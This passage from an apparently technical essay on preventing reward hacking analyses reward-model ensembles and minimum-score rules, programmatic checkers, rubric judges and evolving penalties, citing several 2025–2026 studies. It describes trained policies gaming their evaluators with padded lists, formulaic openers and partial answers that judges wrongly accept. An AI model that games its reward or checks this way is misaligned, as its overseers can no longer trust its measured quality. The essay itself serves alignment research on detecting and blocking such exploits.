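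Eisenstein and colleagues used the equivalent test for reward models, in which each model scores the answers that another selected. This can expose an error that only some of the models make, but not one they all share. If five reward models all overrate lists, each will give high scores to the lists the others selected, and the more alike the models are, the better the result looks.

The closest parallel in games to an error shared by reward models is a population of training partners who all have a habit that people lack. Their cross-play scores may be excellent, and the problem appears only when they play with people. Even then, the game's score still measures how well they play. With reward models, someone has to assess the quality of the answers separately, because the models' own scores can't reveal an error they all share.

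Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge that is from another model family and not used in training. A widening gap between the two scores is the sign of exploitation. A fixed bias in either judge shifts all its scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether the gap widens. But if both judges share a preference for lists, both scores rise as the policy writes more lists, and the gap need not widen.

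### A guarantee for the minimum rule

Zhao and colleagues proved that an agent will do reasonably well with a person who acts almost like one of its training partners. For evaluators, we can replace the person with true quality. Suppose that one member $m$ scores every answer the policy can produce within $\varepsilon$ of its true quality. For each of these answers,

$$\min_j r_j(x,y) \le r_m(x,y) \le q(x,y)+\varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q(x,y) \ge \min_j r_j(x,y)-\varepsilon.$$

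If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an answer with a minimum score of 0.8 has a true quality of at least 0.7. Unlike the guarantee for games, this one does not weaken as the number of steps grows.

The mean of an ensemble's scores can overrate an answer by any amount, even when one member is exact. If one of five members is exact and the other four overrate the answer by $M$, the mean overrates it by $0.8M$.

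The proof uses only the fact that member $m$ doesn't overrate an answer by more than $\varepsilon$, and $m$ can differ from one answer to the next. One evaluator may catch padded lists and another invented facts, as long as at least one of them catches each bad answer.

However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that a good answer gets a high minimum score. That requires a second condition. Let $y^*$ be the best available answer, and suppose that no member underrates it by more than $\delta$. The answer $\hat y$ with the highest minimum then satisfies

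$$q(\hat y) \;\ge\; \min_j r_j(\hat y)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; \min_j r_j(y^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; q(y^*)-\delta-\varepsilon.$$

The search therefore loses at most $\delta+\varepsilon$ in quality, so it matters both that some member rejects each bad answer and that no member rejects the best one.

These conditions are hard to check. All the scores must be on the same scale as true quality, which ordinary preference data don't ensure. By Afrin and Shihab's argument, the members' scores alone can't establish $\varepsilon$, and a value that holds at the start of training may not hold later.

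### One dissenting evaluator

Suppose three evaluators score a sound answer 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, and all three give a padded list 0.9. A fourth evaluator penalizes padding and gives the sound answer 0.6 and the list 0.2. A fifth is incompetent and gives the sound answer 0.1 and the list 0.9. Each cell in the table shows the combined score for the sound answer, then for the list.

| Members | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
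|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | 0.667, 0.900 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.62, 0.90 |
| With the padding critic | 0.650, 0.725 | 0.65, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.42 |
| With the incompetent member too | 0.540, 0.760 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.48 |

Every rule chooses the list when the ensemble contains only the original three evaluators. Adding the padding critic changes the choice under the minimum rule and the disagreement penalty, but not under the mean or median. Even if the critic gave the list zero, the list would still have the higher mean score, at 0.675 against 0.65. A weighted mean would choose the sound answer only if the critic had more than about 37% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting.

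The minimum rule chooses the list again because the incompetent member underrates the sound answer so badly. The guarantee still holds, but it isn't much help. If the critic is accurate to within 0.1, the list's minimum score of 0.2 implies only that its quality is at least 0.1.

Ignoring the lowest score does not solve this, because it discards the critic's low score for the list along with the incompetent member's low score for the sound answer. The second-lowest scores are 0.6 for the sound answer and 0.9 for the list, so the list wins. The rule would work if a second critic also gave the list 0.2 and the sound answer 0.6. A rule that uses the $(k+1)$-th lowest score can tolerate $k$ members that wrongly score a good answer low, but it needs at least $k+1$ members that score each bad answer low.

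### Requirements for a useful member

For every exploit the policy can reach, the ensemble must include a member that rejects it without also rejecting good answers. The combination rule must also give that member's score enough weight to change the result. The padding critic meets the first requirement, but the mean rule gives its score too little weight.

Measuring how much scores differ doesn't distinguish a useful ensemble member from an incompetent one. The critic's two scores differ from the first evaluator's by a total of 0.8, and the incompetent member's by 0.6. Both would look diverse, although only the critic helps. Researchers who train incompatible game partners have a similar problem with partners that sabotage the game, and they solve it by requiring partners to remain competent.

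Under the minimum rule, an evaluator can be useful even if it detects only one flaw. A member that gave full marks to everything except padded lists would be a poor general judge, but it would block that exploit without doing harm. Simple checks are therefore more attractive under this rule than in a vote. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists with a regular expression, a short text-search pattern, and could see the exploit spreading while their ensemble rewarded it. But a check that rejected every list would be too strict, since some of the answers people preferred were lists.

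The requirements also help explain why the minimum rule did no better than other rules in the experiments. When every member rewarded an exploit, there was no low score for the rule to select. The rule could still give a good answer a low score if one member rated it unfairly.

### Other data and other raters

One obvious way to vary an ensemble's members is to train them on different preference pairs. In a 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in two and trained a reward model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and the other to measure its quality. Both scores rose, but a gap appeared between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The split exposed some errors, but the two halves presumably contained similar human biases, and the underlying models had the same pretraining data.

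In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried data aimed at known exploits. They trained a policy to reply to patients in mental-health counseling, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' annotations. During training, the reward model's score kept rising while quality on an outside benchmark fell. The policy had learned habits such as asking several questions at once.

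The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits and the preferred reply showed none. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original pairs and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, rising from 78.5% to 78.6%. A new policy also exploited the retrained model, mostly in different ways.

The new data depended considerably on the old reward model. Each preferred reply had to score above the 75th percentile on that model, so the pairs could carry over errors that the researchers had not identified. Still, the change in exploits suggests that training a policy on the minimum of the old and new scores might block exploits that only one of the models rewards. Baldo and colleagues did not report this experiment. It would fail if each model also gives high scores to the other's exploits, which is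 possible because the policy in each run may not have found every exploit its model rewards.

There is much less evidence on using different raters. Psychologists' annotations evidently didn't make the counseling reward model safe to optimize. Baldo and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language models' answers with a shared, calibrated rubric. Reward models trained on different experts' ratings might therefore differ considerably. But experts can disagree because of noise or different clinical views, as well as because one group is wrong, and the minimum rule would let any group veto an answer.

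### Programmatic checks

A program can check some properties exactly, so it needn't share the biases that reward models learn from preference data. But it can still reward bad answers if it checks too little.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this with a task in which a language model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. The correct answer has 12 digits, but the grading program checks only the last two. An answer with ten wrong digits can therefore receive the same reward as a perfect one.

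The example also shows how members can complement each other. Six copies of the original program would detect no more errors than one copy. But if six programs each check a different pair of digits, the minimum of their scores is 1 when the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 0.83 for an answer with one wrong pair. If one of the six programs is missing, even the minimum can't detect an error in the pair it would have checked.

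Programs can also be too strict. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a maths checker that rejected the correct answer $f(x)=2x$ because it was in a box. Under a minimum rule, such a checker would act like the incompetent evaluator in the example. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, accepted different formats but also gave credit for partly correct sets of solutions. *Hybrid Reinforcement* ties the reward model's finer scores to the result of a rule-based check, so the checker limits the scores the reward model can give. This method still depends on the checker recognizing correct answers.

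Answer checks also leave the rest of a response open to exploitation. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that policies answering medical multiple-choice questions revealed the answer directly or ignored the required structure. It addresses these failures by adding penalties for them to the reward.

*Anchor* (2026) gives program checks more authority than an ordinary weighted sum would. It scores agents that produce plans in business software. If $c$ is the percentage of constraints that a plan meets, $o$ is its score for optimality and $h$ its score for documentation and isolation, the reward is

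$$R = \begin{cases} 0.25c & \text{if } c<100,\\ 0.25c+0.60o+0.15h & \text{if } c=100,\end{cases}$$

apart from some failures that set it to zero. A plan that meets nine of ten constraints gets 22.5 points, however good it is otherwise. With a simple weighted sum, it could get 97.5. A plan that meets every constraint gets at least 25, so it always beats one that doesn't. Unlike a plain minimum, this rule also rewards each further constraint that an imperfect plan meets, which gives the policy something to learn from.

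### The same judges with a different question

Evaluators can also differ in what they are asked to judge. Even evaluators from different model families may all overlook what a question leaves out if they are all asked the same question.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and science questions. During training, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checked each answer against a rubric. The researchers then used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as an outside panel.

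In one study, a three-member panel checked criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, made about seven times as many of these errors. Yet both judges made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. This suggests that some weaknesses come from the task of checking rubrics, though it doesn't prove that the judges failed on the same answers.

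The panel members also gave opposite verdicts depending on whether they used the rubric. They compared answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% without it. The same three models judged in both cases, so a difference between model families can't explain the reversal.

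On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% concerned verified truth or things to avoid. A fourth judge using the same rubric would probably have left out the same penalties.

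Results were more favorable on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, where the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the end of training. However, 76.1% of HealthBench's weight also rewards inclusion, so it may not detect some of the same faults. The judgements without a rubric came from language models too, and the study had only one training run per configuration. It also used those judgements only to evaluate finished policies, whereas a policy trained against them would start to exploit their errors.

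Adding a question to an evaluation has little effect if its answer gets too little weight in the combined score. *AutoRule* (2025) has a language model answer yes or no to whether a response follows each of several rules, then adds the proportion of rules followed to the reward model's score. The paper argues that these simpler judgements are less prone to error. But the proportion can't exceed 1, so a policy could break every rule and still get a higher total score if doing so raised the reward model's score by more than a point.

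### Adding checks as exploits appear

Since nobody can list every exploit in advance, Baldo and colleagues add new checks during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers along with their reward-model scores. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly and can add one penalty at a time. A second language model checks every new answer against the active penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. The system drops a penalty when no sampled answer triggers it.

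The table compares this method with ordinary reward-model training on two tasks, counseling and story writing, using scores from an outside benchmark for each.

| Task | Training reward | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | With evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

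The penalties raised the best scores and reduced the later decline. In counseling, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark, so its scores might have favored policies that avoided the habits the penalties targeted. But the policy with penalties still finished with a higher score when Kimi K3 judged the conversations, 4.06 against 3.54.

This method meets the requirements better than a fixed ensemble in one respect, because it looks for members that reject the exploits the policy has reached. It can respond only after an exploit appears, and only if a language model recognizes the behavior as undesirable. The penalties are also fixed in size, so a large enough gain from the reward model could still outweigh them.

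Reading many answers together reveals problems that don't show in a single answer. Under ordinary training, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story came to contain the word "galactic". One such reply or story may be good on its own, so an evaluator that sees only one answer at a time could score each accurately and still miss the repetition. Even adding such an accurate evaluator to an ensemble that uses its members' lowest score wouldn't prevent the repetition. Showing the reward model the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation didn't stop exploitation either.
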